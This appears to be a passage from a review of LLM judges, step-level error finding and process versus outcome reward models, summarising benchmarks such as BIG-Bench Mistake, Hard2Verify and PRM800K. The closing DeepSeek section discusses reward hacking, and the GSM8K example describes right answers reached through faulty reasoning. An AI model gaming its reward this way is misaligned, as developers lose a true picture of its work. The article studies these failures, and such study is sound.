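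A judge that ignores order isn't necessarily accurate. On creative writing, Kimi-K2.6 contradicted itself on only 11% of pairs but agreed with the human preference just 56% of the time, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted itself on 62% and agreed 58% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which studied 21 judge models and was not specific to long texts, found that judges can give the same verdict when asked again and still have a severe position bias. It also found that raw agreement overstated every model's ability to discriminate by 33 to 41 percentage points compared with a measure that corrects for chance.

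A longer output can contain more material that looks like a good answer to a judge. In one LongJudgeBench task, a user asks how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The candidate report spends most of its roughly 12,000 tokens on the syntax of the simulation software and other general topics, and only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87.

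In another case, the user asks how to implement Streamable HTTP, a communication method Anthropic had recently released. The report is about 14,000 tokens long and mostly describes a different kind of streaming. Qwen3-Max treated the two as the same and scored the report 8.85, while the human score was 5.37. It might have made the same mistake just as easily on a shorter report, since it lacked the knowledge to tell the two apart.

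Chen and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate failures, so the cases don't show how common such failures are. A gap of more than three points may also partly reflect the judge's general leniency, which wouldn't change a ranking if it applied equally to every report.

### Does accuracy fall as outputs get longer?

To look at length separately, Chen and colleagues divided each of their six datasets into four equal groups by output length. They used four of the stronger judges, without rubrics or references. Accuracy generally fell from the shortest group to the longest on the research reports in their original layout, the scientific surveys and the chains of reasoning. On the plain-text research reports, it peaked in the second-shortest group. On creative writing, it did not fall, and some judges did better on longer texts. The medical reviews showed no consistent pattern.

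Even where accuracy fell, length may not have been the cause. For example, harder maths problems tend to need longer reasoning. In the survey dataset, each topic has four surveys. The one from a simple baseline system averages about 2,200 tokens, while the others average between 23,000 and 47,000. Going by these averages, the shorter half of the pairs are all comparisons with the baseline, which are probably the easiest to judge. The longest pairs compare two automated systems whose surveys may be of similar quality. Accuracy would then fall with length even if length had no effect on the judge.

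A better test varies the length while keeping the content and the error similar. Huang and colleagues built one, which they call a needle-in-a-haystack test. They had a Gemini model answer each of 100 instructions at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then made two copies of each answer, inserting a false or harmful statement in one and a similar but true or harmless statement at the same place in the other. The judge should always prefer the copy with the true or harmless statement.

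The number of insertion points for a statement grew with length, from one in the shortest answers to eight in the longest, for a total of 36 per instruction across the eight lengths. With 100 instructions and two kinds of error, that makes 7,200 pairs, which matches the reported number if each pair contains one error. If so, a longer answer has more correct text around its single error.

The researchers tested one judge of each main type. A classifier outputs a number, while a generative judge writes out its verdict. GPT-4o, the generative judge, was relatively accurate on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally less accurate on longer answers. It also missed more errors in the middle than near the beginning or end. The classifier, an 8-billion-parameter model called Skywork-Reward, was much less affected by length but better at catching errors near the end. They suggest that classifiers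 learn to focus on the later part of their input because, in training, the two texts they compare begin with the same instruction.

This is the clearest evidence that length itself can make a judge less accurate, though it comes from one generative judge, released in 2024, and one classifier. If GPT-4o scored each copy separately, ties could also explain some of the decline, since a judge may detect one error in 8,000 tokens and still give both copies an 8. The classifier's accuracy held steady as length increased, but that doesn't make classifiers better judges in general. On the main benchmark's reasoning tasks, most classifiers were right about 70% of the time, while the best generative judge reached 90%.

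Outside the reasoning tasks, the main benchmark used models to label which response was best. GPT-4o wrote the criteria and scored the responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the resulting preferences. Chen and colleagues object that this is circular, because judges may score well by sharing the labellers' biases. The preferred responses were also longer on average in every category, which could reflect useful detail or a labeller bias toward length. However, GPT-4o didn't obviously benefit, since its score of 61% was the lowest among the 22 leading models that Huang and colleagues list. The needle test mostly avoids the circularity problem because the right choice depends on which copy contains the planted error, not on a model's preference.

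### Long sources and failures of format

A judge of a research report may also have to read the sources behind it. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on comparing responses based on background material of varying length, up to 128,000 tokens. The accuracy of one judge, the 7-billion-parameter Con-J-Qwen2, fell from 65% with 4,000 tokens to 0.8% with 128,000. Guessing gives 50%, so a score near zero means that the judge mostly failed to give a usable answer. Tang and colleagues found that with long inputs, judges often ignored the required answer format or gave an explanation that contradicted their choice.

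Other judges did not have this problem. Qwen2.5-72B's score rose from 61% at the shortest of these lengths to 81% at the longest, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 58% to 81%. After training on long examples, Con-J-Qwen2 reached 74% at the longest length. Some of the apparent effect of length is therefore a failure to follow instructions, which training can reduce.

### Causes that remain when the text is cut up

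Judging a long output in small pieces seems to remove the difficulty of length when the pieces are isolated facts. In a small check on 500 facts, *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) found that a model judging one fact at a time was right 94% of the time for facts from long answers and 92% for facts from short ones.

Splitting a long output into smaller pieces doesn't give a judge expertise it lacks or make a vague criterion precise. When Bologna and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge, telling it to work sentence by sentence did not consistently bring its judgments closer to the physicians'. On LongJudgeBench, the judges did little better than chance when assessing insight in medical reviews, which average under 5,000 tokens, but did better when assessing the structure of surveys six times as long. The hardest task was judging research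 reports in their original layout, where experts had assessed logical structure, presentation and bias across the whole document.

Splitting a text into sentences can also hide problems that show only in the whole text. A report may give different figures for a drug's effect in its introduction and conclusion, and a judge who sees only one of those sentences may find nothing wrong. Bologna and colleagues also asked whether the answers warned patients about risks, which requires a judge to consider what the answer should have included. The physicians' agreement was 0.24 for whole answers and between 0.27 and 0.43 for sentences, depending on how the team combined the ratings.

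## How well people and models find the location of an error

Noticing that an output contains an error, finding the error and fixing it are separate tasks. In the cosine problem, a calculator gives about −0.88 for cos 568° and +0.88 for cos 28°, so a checker can reject the answer without reading any of the steps. The mismatch doesn't show that step 3 is wrong, and a model that has identified step 3 as wrong still has to come up with the correct identity. When a model fails to improve a wrong answer, it may have failed at any of the three tasks.

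### An experiment that separated finding from fixing

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested finding errors separately from fixing them. It used five kinds of puzzle: sorting words alphabetically, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic, and closing sequences of brackets. PaLM 2, a Google model, wrote out its reasoning in numbered steps. The dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 of these reasoning traces, each labelled with its first wrong step or as having none.

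For four of the tasks, at least three people labelled every trace. They had no special expertise, but their agreement was between 0.979 and 0.998, where 1 is perfect. A program did most of the labelling for the bracket puzzles.

GPT-4 did best of the five models the team tested. When it saw the whole trace and had to name the first wrong step, or say there was none, it was right 39.8% of the time. When the team asked about each step separately and took the first rejected step as the answer, it was right 52.9% of the time. Asking it to reason in writing before each step's verdict lowered this to 43.4%.

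Tyen and colleagues also checked how well a reported mistake predicted a wrong final answer. On their measure, a rule that called every answer wrong would score 78, because about 85% of the answers were wrong. GPT-4 beat this rule on four of the five tasks when asked about each step separately, but by less than 8 points.

### The false-alarm trade-off

The overall figures hide a cost, because most traces in the dataset contain an error. The following averages over the five tasks, calculated from the published results, separate the two kinds of trace:

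| What GPT-4 had to do | Found the exact first error in a faulty trace | Recognised an error-free trace |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole trace and name the first error | 35% | 84% |
| Judge each step separately | 50% | 78% |
| Judge each step separately after written reasoning | 44% | 36% |

One task had only six error-free traces. Without it, the last column would read 81%, 73% and 45%, which is the same pattern.

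Tyen and colleagues suggest that each verdict is another chance to raise a false alarm. If a critic wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps, an error-free trace of 25 steps passes 78% of the time. If it wrongly rejects 8%, the trace passes 12% of the time. GPT-4's results on the bracket puzzles, where traces average 24.5 steps, are close to these figures. It passed 79% of the error-free traces when it judged steps directly and 14% when it reasoned in writing first.

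A false alarm can also make a critic miss the real error in a faulty trace. If the critic wrongly rejects step 2, it never gets to the error in step 6. This may explain why written reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy on faulty logical deduction traces from 67% to 11%. On shuffled objects, however, it raised accuracy from 63% to 92%.

The better method therefore depends on how often the generator makes mistakes. Based on the averages in the table, judging each step gives more correct results than asking one question about the whole trace only if more than about 30% of traces contain an error. A user who minds missed errors more than false alarms would switch to judging each step at a lower percentage.

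### Repairing an answer from a known location

To test whether PaLM 2 could fix a mistake without having to find it, the team gave the model the true location of its first mistake. The model kept the earlier steps, sampled up to eight new versions of the faulty step to find one that differed from the original, and continued from there to a final answer. For comparison, the team repeated the procedure from randomly chosen locations.

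| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers lost, true location | Right answers lost, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 24% | 12% | 11% | 16% |
| Shuffled objects | 44% | 20% | 7% | 7% |
| Logical deduction | 37% | 22% | 11% | 13% |
| Arithmetic | 18% | 11% | 0% | 9% |
| Brackets | 18% | 5% | 7% | 16% |

Knowing the error's location roughly doubled the number of repairs on most tasks and more than tripled it on the bracket task. Restarting from a random point also fixes some answers, because any restart before the error gives the model another try at the faulty step.

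With the true error location, correction could change a right answer only if the trace contained a wrong step. Rewriting that step sometimes led to a wrong answer. Most tasks had only 45 right answers, so the 11% loss in word sorting is five traces.

The title's claim that models can correct errors is somewhat overstated, since PaLM 2 left between 56% and 82% of the wrong answers unfixed even when it was given the point to restart from. But the method was deliberately simple, allowing only one restart, and the model could make a new mistake after it.

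Whether backtracking improves accuracy also depends on how many answers are right to begin with. On the shuffled objects task, Tyen and colleagues calculate that backtracking would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. On these figures, it stops helping once initial accuracy reaches about 87%.

In practice, nobody supplies the true location. The team simulated imperfect critics that gave the true location in a set share of cases and a wrong one in the rest. On most tasks, the percentage of wrong answers fixed exceeded the percentage of right answers lost once the critic was about 60–70% accurate. This threshold is rough because comparing the two percentages is fair only when right and wrong answers are equally common, and because gains already exceeded losses with random locations on three of the five tasks.

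GPT-4's 52.9% fell short of the threshold. A smaller PaLM 2 model, trained to find mistakes on four of the tasks and tested on the fifth, also fell short, with accuracy ranging from 6% to 38%. It still beat the larger PaLM 2, which had read whole traces without this training, on four of the five tasks.

### People disagree more about harder work

The near-perfect human agreement on BIG-Bench Mistake partly reflects its simple tasks. Zheng and colleagues found less agreement on competition maths. Their experts hesitated so much over problems they couldn't solve that the team gave them reference solutions. Even then, the first three experts agreed on the error's location in only 48% of the faulty solutions kept from the hardest set, and they agreed on 80% of the error-free solutions in that set. For school arithmetic, the figures were 67% and 96%.

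The team kept a solution only if three experts, out of at most five, gave the same answer. It dropped about 30% of solutions overall. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the errors that experts found hardest to locate, so a model's score doesn't measure how well it handles them.

In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) raise a similar doubt about the human labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. Annotators qualified by matching reference labels more than 75% of the time, so Pisano and Navigli infer that up to a quarter of the labels could be wrong. They instead use planning puzzles, where a program can check whether each move is possible, whether it puts the goal out of reach and whether it belongs to an optimal solution. This removes disagreement over the labels, but it only works for problems with formal rules.

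### Does knowing the right answer help?

A critic might miss an error because it can't solve the problem itself. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested this in *LLMs cannot spot math errors* by giving models a correct solution alongside the faulty one. On school word problems, GPT-4o's accuracy at naming the first wrong step rose from 54.5% to 63.6%, compared with 18.3% for random guessing. On harder problems it rose from 39.3% to 43.7%, compared with 9.5% for guessing. Every solution contained an error, so the experiment doesn't measure false alarms.

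A reference solution may take a different approach from the faulty one, which makes the two hard to compare line by line. The team had each model first rewrite the reference to follow the original attempt as closely as possible. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the harder problems to 49.4%. But it lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model specialised in solving maths problems, on the school problems to 19.1%, from 45.0% with no reference. When rewriting, this model often kept the original error and added contradictory steps later to reach the known answer.

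Whether a model found the error depended little on whether it could solve the problem, and more on the kind of error. When the error was a misreading of the question, models tended to point to a step well after it, perhaps because the early steps look reasonable until their consequences appear. Models showed no such delay with calculation errors.

### Long chains of reasoning

The traces in these tests average only 5 to 25 steps. Models that reason at length before answering produce much more text, including false starts and corrections. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a benchmark of 1,236 of these long chains of thought on maths, programming, science and general reasoning, with an average length of 4,418 tokens. The team divided each chain into sections, about 16 on average, and asked critics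 to find every section with an error.

The best critic, GPT-4-turbo, found 57% of the faulty sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. Reasoning models had no advantage as critics. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 27.0 on a measure that combines the two percentages, compared with 40.8 for GPT-4-turbo and 37.8 for the small GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own reasoning chains than on those of other models, which suggests that models may struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback.

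He et al. found that prompted critics did markedly worse on chains of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on chains of 1,000 to 3,000. Process reward models, which score the sections in order, were less affected by length but did worse overall. The study didn't control for problem difficulty, so length may not be the whole cause. Critics were best at recognising calculation errors and generally worst at recognising a bad choice of strategy, where each line may be correct.

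### What has changed since 2023

The strongest evidence that models have improved comes from olympiad-level proofs. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 recent competition problems. Mathematicians then judged all 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions, rejecting any step that lacked sufficient justification or built on an earlier mistake.

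From GPT-5's verdicts on individual steps, the team calculated a score of 89.5 for deciding whether a solution contained any error and 75.7 for naming the first one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.5 and 62.8. These scores are harmonic means like those on Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, so a critic that passes everything scores zero. Locating an error is still harder than detecting one, as it was for GPT-4, but the broad claim that models can't find reasoning errors is no longer true of the best ones. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so current models may do better.

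Asking for a verdict on every step, rather than directly for the first error, now helps some models and hurts others. GPT-5 scored 69.7 when asked directly for the first error, six points lower than when asked for a verdict on each step. Step verdicts raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by ten points but lowered the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B by twelve. Of the 23 models compared, 12 scored higher with step verdicts and 11 scored lower.

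Reasoning before giving a verdict made GPT-4 reject many error-free traces, but it now helps some models. More reasoning raised the step-level score of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 61.5 to 74.6. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote over up to 16 quicker verdicts made little difference.

On hard proofs, weaker critics now fail mainly because they accept almost every step, rather than because they raise false alarms. The published averages for Llama-3.3-70B imply that it accepted about 98% of the error-free solutions and located the error in about 1% of the faulty ones. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input, and Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step.

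Success on easier problems poorly predicts performance on these proofs. Llama-3.3-70B had scored 58.0 on Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, and the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 there to 37.3 on these proofs. Pandit and colleagues found that critics ranked roughly in order of their ability to solve hard problems. This is compatible with the weak link that Srivatsa and colleagues found, because a critic may need a certain level of mathematical skill without having to solve each problem it checks.

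Work from 2026 improves on parts of this. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) sets the stricter goal of finding every error in a proof. Its method, which checks a proof in blocks, matched the baseline at this task on Pandit and colleagues' proofs and beat it on ArxivMathGradingBench. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports results on Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, where a model trained on automatically guessed step labels scored very low and a model with large-scale training on step labels had the best overall score. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) still describes finding the earliest error as difficult for strong critics, though it cites the 2024 and 2025 benchmarks as evidence.

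### Finding the decisive step in an agent's run

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web or changing a database. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the effects of an early bad decision may not appear until many steps later, and that the agent may fail without an error message.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. They call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several such errors, they use the earliest. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs and were unsure about 15–30% of their cases.

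The best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs but the decisive step in only 14.2%. One method repeatedly had a model choose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. If each choice is right 80% of the time, five choices in a row will all be right only 33% of the time.

On runs from a hand-designed system, the best step accuracy was 8.77%. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, calculate that always naming the last step would have scored 12% on these runs. Later systems score up to 28% on these runs and up to 52% on runs from automatically designed systems, where always naming the first step scores 16%.

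Naagarajan and Streif also examined 596 failures by a customer-service agent. After each change the agent made to the database, they tested whether the correct actions could still produce the desired result. A step made that result impossible in only 66 failures (11.1%). In the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible.

The convention is to label these omissions at the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the last step. In three sets made up largely of such failures, always choosing the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. GPT-4o did worse because it tended to pick an earlier cause. When the researchers told another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, about the convention, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another. Much of its apparent failure therefore came from using a different definition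 of an error's location.

Other scoring rules can also reward a critic that doesn't read the output. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests 20 models on the runs of tool-using agents, counts a critic's judgment of a run as correct if the critic and the annotators both report no error. A critic that never reports an error would therefore get a score equal to the share of error-free runs.

Researchers can be sure where an error is if they insert it themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs. Its makers inserted one controlled error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. Pandit and colleagues object to a maths benchmark with inserted errors because such errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own.

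### Errors with no single location

Some errors, such as the customer-service agent's omissions, have no single location. If the agent never issues a refund, it could have issued one at any of several steps, and every step it did take may be correct. A gap in a proof is easier to locate. In one of Pandit and colleagues' proofs, a case analysis skipped a branch, and the annotators could mark that step as incomplete.

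When two distant passages contradict each other, the error could be in either one. In the earlier example of a report with conflicting figures for a drug's effect, suppose the introduction gives a 30% reduction in risk and the conclusion gives 13%. A critic that reads in order and has no access to the source can object only when it reaches the conclusion. If the true figure is 13%, the error is in the introduction, so backtracking from the conclusion would keep the wrong figure and might change the right one to match it. Useful feedback would identify both passages as conflicting and leave open which one to change until somebody has checked the source.

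A report can be poorly organised without containing a false statement. If it uses a term in its second section and explains it in its fifth, the writer could move the explanation, add a short definition or postpone the first use. Each repair changes a different place, so the location of the error depends on which repair the writer chooses. A critic can describe the problem, but a test that accepts only one step number would mark some reasonable answers as wrong.

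Many outputs also have several separate errors. Naagarajan and Streif report that in TRAIL, a collection of 143 annotated agent runs, 81% of the runs contain more than one marked error, with an average of four. A critic that correctly identifies only the first error can therefore miss most of the errors in a run.

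## Training on step-level and span-level feedback

Researchers train critics on local labels, then use the critics' scores to choose among finished outputs or as rewards when training a generator. The evidence that local labels help is stronger for critics than for generators.

### Training the two kinds of reward model

To build an outcome reward model, researchers have a generator write many solutions to problems with known answers, and a program labels each solution by whether its final answer is correct. A language model then learns to predict that label from the text. Uesato and colleagues train theirs to predict the finished solution's label after every step, so its prediction after step 2 of the cosine solution estimates the chance that the finished solution will be right. Lightman and colleagues use only the prediction at the end of the solution.

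A process reward model needs a label for each step, and people provided these labels in both studies. The model reads the solution and predicts "correct" or "incorrect" at the end of each step. For Uesato and colleagues, the label covers all the steps so far, so it stays "incorrect" after the first mistake, whereas Lightman and colleagues' model predicts whether each individual step is correct.

### Combining step scores into one score

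This difference affects how to turn the step scores into a score for the whole solution. If each score covers all the steps so far, the last score covers the whole solution. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product of the scores is the probability that every step is correct. Another option is to use the lowest step score, on the view that a solution is only as good as its weakest step.

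These rules can disagree. Suppose a critic scores each step separately and has to choose between a long solution with many small doubts and a short one with a single large doubt:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten steps, each 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.99, 0.70, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

The product is higher for B because A's ten small doubts together lower it more than B's one large doubt. The minimum is higher for A because it doesn't depend on how many steps are doubtful. Scoring by the last step also favours B, but only because it leaves out the doubt about step 2.

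In Lightman and colleagues' main test, selecting solutions by the product of their step scores solved 78.2% of problems and selecting by the minimum solved 77.6%, so the rule for combining scores hardly mattered for picking among finished solutions. It matters more when a generator is trained to raise the combined score, because the generator can learn to exploit the rule.

### School arithmetic: similar answers, different reasoning

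Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often human raters found a wrong step in solutions with the right answer.

In the table, "imitation" means the generator learned to reproduce human-written solutions. The team counts this as process supervision because it covers every step. In each case the system wrote 96 solutions and chose one by majority vote on the answer or with the help of a reward model.

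| How the generator learned | How the system chose | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
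| Imitation, then outcome-model rewards | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then process-model rewards | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding final answers gave nearly the same final-answer error as imitation and needed far less supervision per problem, but the reasoning was worse. In a problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days, the generator wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the right answer, 12.

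The reasoning figures are noisy. The 19.8% is an average over raters. It would be 7.9% if both raters had to find an error and 31.7% if one were enough. The corresponding range for the 11.4% is 4.8% to 18.0%, so the two ranges overlap.

The outcome reward model did almost as well as the process reward model. The outcome model's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that learning to recognise a sound step is easier than working out the answer internally. If so, an outcome reward model can become an approximate step checker without any step labels.

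They caution that this may depend on the domain, because in simple arithmetic a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer. On the hardest problems that Zheng and colleagues collected, wrong steps often do lead to the right answer, so final-answer labels there are much less reliable for judging whether the steps are correct.

The team had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, so they made the process reward model by training the outcome reward model further on those labels. The comparison is therefore between an outcome reward model and the same kind of model with extra training on step labels.

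In the last two rows, the generator learned to imitate text that a critic had selected. The critic was either the outcome reward model, which picked the best of 96 complete solutions, or the process reward model, which picked the best of 96 candidates for each step in turn. Both versions produced better final answers than imitation alone, but choosing step by step brought no extra benefit.

### Competition maths: many more step labels

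Lightman and colleagues tested step labels on harder problems and at a much larger scale. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition problems. To avoid spending effort on obvious failures, the team mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but that their current process reward model rated highly.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" did not train the generator on the reward models' scores. The generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and each reward model picked one. The process reward model's choice was right on 78.2% of problems and the outcome reward model's on 72.4%, while majority voting was right on 69.6%. The process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions.

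The process reward model also scored highest on 234 questions from recent exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition maths, with 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. The exams came out after the generator's pre-training data was assembled, so the generator is unlikely to have seen the questions. On the calculus questions, the outcome reward model scored 68.9%, below the 80.0% for majority voting.

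This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels, because the outcome reward model was trained on a different set of solutions, about ten times as large and not deliberately biased towards convincing mistakes. In its training data, solutions were also labelled correct even if they reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

A fairer test needed several kinds of label for the same solutions, which would have cost too much with human labellers. The team used their large process reward model as a substitute. They trained small critics on identical sets of solutions, varying only the labels:

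- a label from the large model for each step up to the first mistake
- one verdict per solution from the large model, based on whether it found any mistake
- one verdict per solution from a check of the final answer

Each small critic then chose among 500 solutions per problem. Critics trained on step labels did best at every training set size. Those trained on the large model's verdicts came next, and those trained on final-answer checks did worst.

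The two whole-solution baselines support different comparisons with step labels. The large model already rejects right answers with faulty reasoning, so the gap between its verdicts and the step labels shows the value of knowing where the first mistake is. The gap between final-answer checks and step labels also includes the harm from accepting those lucky answers. Lightman and colleagues consider the first comparison more relevant, because lucky answers may be less common in other domains. The second is the practical comparison for a developer who has only an answer key.

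The step labels in these experiments came from a model rather than people, and a model probably labels similar mistakes more consistently. But the results support the view that marking where an error occurs is useful in itself.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier arithmetic results to scale. In their experiments, a small number of step labels performed about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and a larger number of step labels performed better. Uesato and colleagues had 9,856 step labels, about one-eightieth as many as PRM800K. Lightman and colleagues also used harder problems, which may have contributed to the difference.

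### Separate rewards for parts of a prose answer

Wu and colleagues tested local rewards on prose, which usually has no single checkable answer. They trained a small model, T5-large, to answer ambiguous factual questions using supplied passages. The reference answers averaged about 65 words, which is long only compared with one-line replies.

They trained a separate reward model for each type of fault, and compared this approach with a single reward learned from people's overall preferences:

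| Fault | When the generator gets the reward | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | After each part of a sentence | 69.6% |
| False or unverifiable facts | After each sentence | 77.8% |
| Missing information | After the whole answer | 70.9% |
| All faults together, as one preference | After the whole answer | 57.2% |

The first two accuracies measure how often the model correctly labels a piece of text, and the last two measure how often it picks the better of two answers, where guessing gives 50%. So a reward model could learn to judge completeness fairly well but could barely learn overall preference. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that whole-answer judgements are more ambiguous when they cover every quality at once. The completeness and preference models both judge the whole answer, so the benefit comes from asking a narrower question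 rather than from judging a smaller piece of text.

Human annotators found fewer errors of fact and relevance in answers from the generator trained with separate rewards than in answers from the one trained on preferences. Preference training also reduced factual errors, but it made the answers more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. Annotators also compared the completeness of the two generators' answers to 200 questions. They preferred the generator trained with separate rewards on 39 questions, the one trained on preferences on 19, and neither on 142.

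The overall comparison was closer, with 61 wins, 49 losses and 90 ties. If the two generators were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. Separate rewards clearly reduced the faults they targeted, but the study doesn't establish that readers preferred the answers overall.

This experiment changed both the number of qualities rewarded and the size of the text units. A second experiment, on reducing toxic language, changed only the timing and placement of the reward. An existing classifier gives any text a toxicity score T between 0 and 1. In one condition, the generator received 1 − T for its complete output. In the other, sentence j received the fall in toxicity that it caused:

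r_j = T(sentences before j) − T(sentences up to and including j)

When these rewards are added up, the intermediate scores cancel. The total is the toxicity of the empty text minus the toxicity of the complete output, which differs from the single reward only by a constant. Both generators therefore had the same overall goal, but only one received feedback on how each sentence changed the score.

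Wu and colleagues generated four outputs per prompt, took the highest toxicity score among them, and averaged these scores across prompts. The average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with the single reward, and 0.081 after training with sentence rewards, which also lowered toxicity in fewer training steps. This is unusually direct evidence that feedback that locates a problem helps a generator learn, although outputs were limited to 48 tokens.

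### Step-level training for long writing

*LongDPO* (Ping, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied step-level training to outputs of thousands of words. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator without a separate reward model, using pairs of texts to make the preferred text more likely and the rejected text less likely.

LongDPO compares alternative next sections of the same draft, whereas ordinary DPO for long writing compares complete outputs. At each of up to four levels, the generator writes four candidate sections of up to 2,048 tokens each. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, scores them on seven criteria and checks them against a store of facts from the earlier sections. The highest-scoring consistent candidate becomes the preferred section, and a random alternative becomes the rejected one.

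If even the preferred section scores poorly, the larger model writes a critique with suggestions, and the generator uses them to write a better version. Training then raises the probability of the preferred section given the draft so far.

The team tested the method on two generators, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. GPT-4o rated the quality of their writing out of 100:

| Training | Llama-based generator | Qwen-based generator |
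|---|---|---|
| No further training | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| DPO on complete outputs | 85.7 | 85.1 |
| Step-level, no critiques | 86.3 | 85.1 |
| Step-level, generator's own critiques | 87.0 | 87.2 |
| Step-level, larger model's critiques | 88.2 | 88.4 |

The full method beat ordinary DPO by about three points, but most of the gain came from the critiques. Without critiques, step-level training beat DPO by 0.6 points for one generator and by almost nothing for the other. On outputs of at least 4,000 words, where locating faults should matter most, step-level training without critiques scored lower than DPO with the Llama-based generator (79.5 against 80.9) and higher with the Qwen-based one (80.2 against 78.8).

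In another test, Ping and colleagues trained on the same data with either the ordinary DPO objective or the step-level one. On a benchmark of long writing tasks with detailed instructions, the step-level objective added 1.1 to 2.2 points on each measure, so its benefit seems real but small. Human judges also favoured the full method, but they compared it with the original generators rather than with DPO, so we can't tell from their ratings how much of the improvement came from the step-level objective and how much from training in general.

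### Why DeepSeek set process reward models aside

The most influential evidence against training on step scores comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the company DeepSeek trained models with 660 billion parameters to reason at length. One of them, R1-Zero, learned from rewards based on simple rules that checked whether the final answer was right and whether the output followed the required format.

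DeepSeek tried process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps, early in the project but dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, lists the reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned step scorer also needs its own retraining and "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model being trained gets a higher score by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task better.

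The first two reasons concern steps, and they match the problems annotators have with long reasoning that doubles back and corrects itself. Reward hacking, however, can affect any learned scorer. DeepSeek saw it with its "helpful" reward model, which is not a process reward model, and avoided both kinds of learned reward model when training R1-Zero. The case is therefore stronger evidence for using rules instead of learned scores, where rules are available, than for judging whole outputs instead of steps. The reasons also explain one project's decision and don't come from a controlled comparison.

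Rewards for final answers have worked where a program can check the answer. In experiments by Uesato and colleagues, these rewards reduced the error rate of a generator that had seen only a few worked examples. The rate fell from 54.3% to 36.4% when the generator gave one answer per problem. DeepSeek used the approach at a larger scale to train R1-Zero, in a run of about 198 hours on 512 GPUs. *ConsensusBench* (2026) describes such training as the dominant approach for reasoning models, while process reward models are expensive to train and often generalise poorly beyond the kinds of steps they were trained on.

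*ConsensusBench* also acknowledges that, under outcome rewards, credit assignment remains "essentially unsolved" as reasoning gets longer. It proposes a compromise, which is to divide the final result into intermediate results that a program can also verify. This gives the generator more local feedback without a learned judge of reasoning quality, but only on problems that have intermediate results to check.

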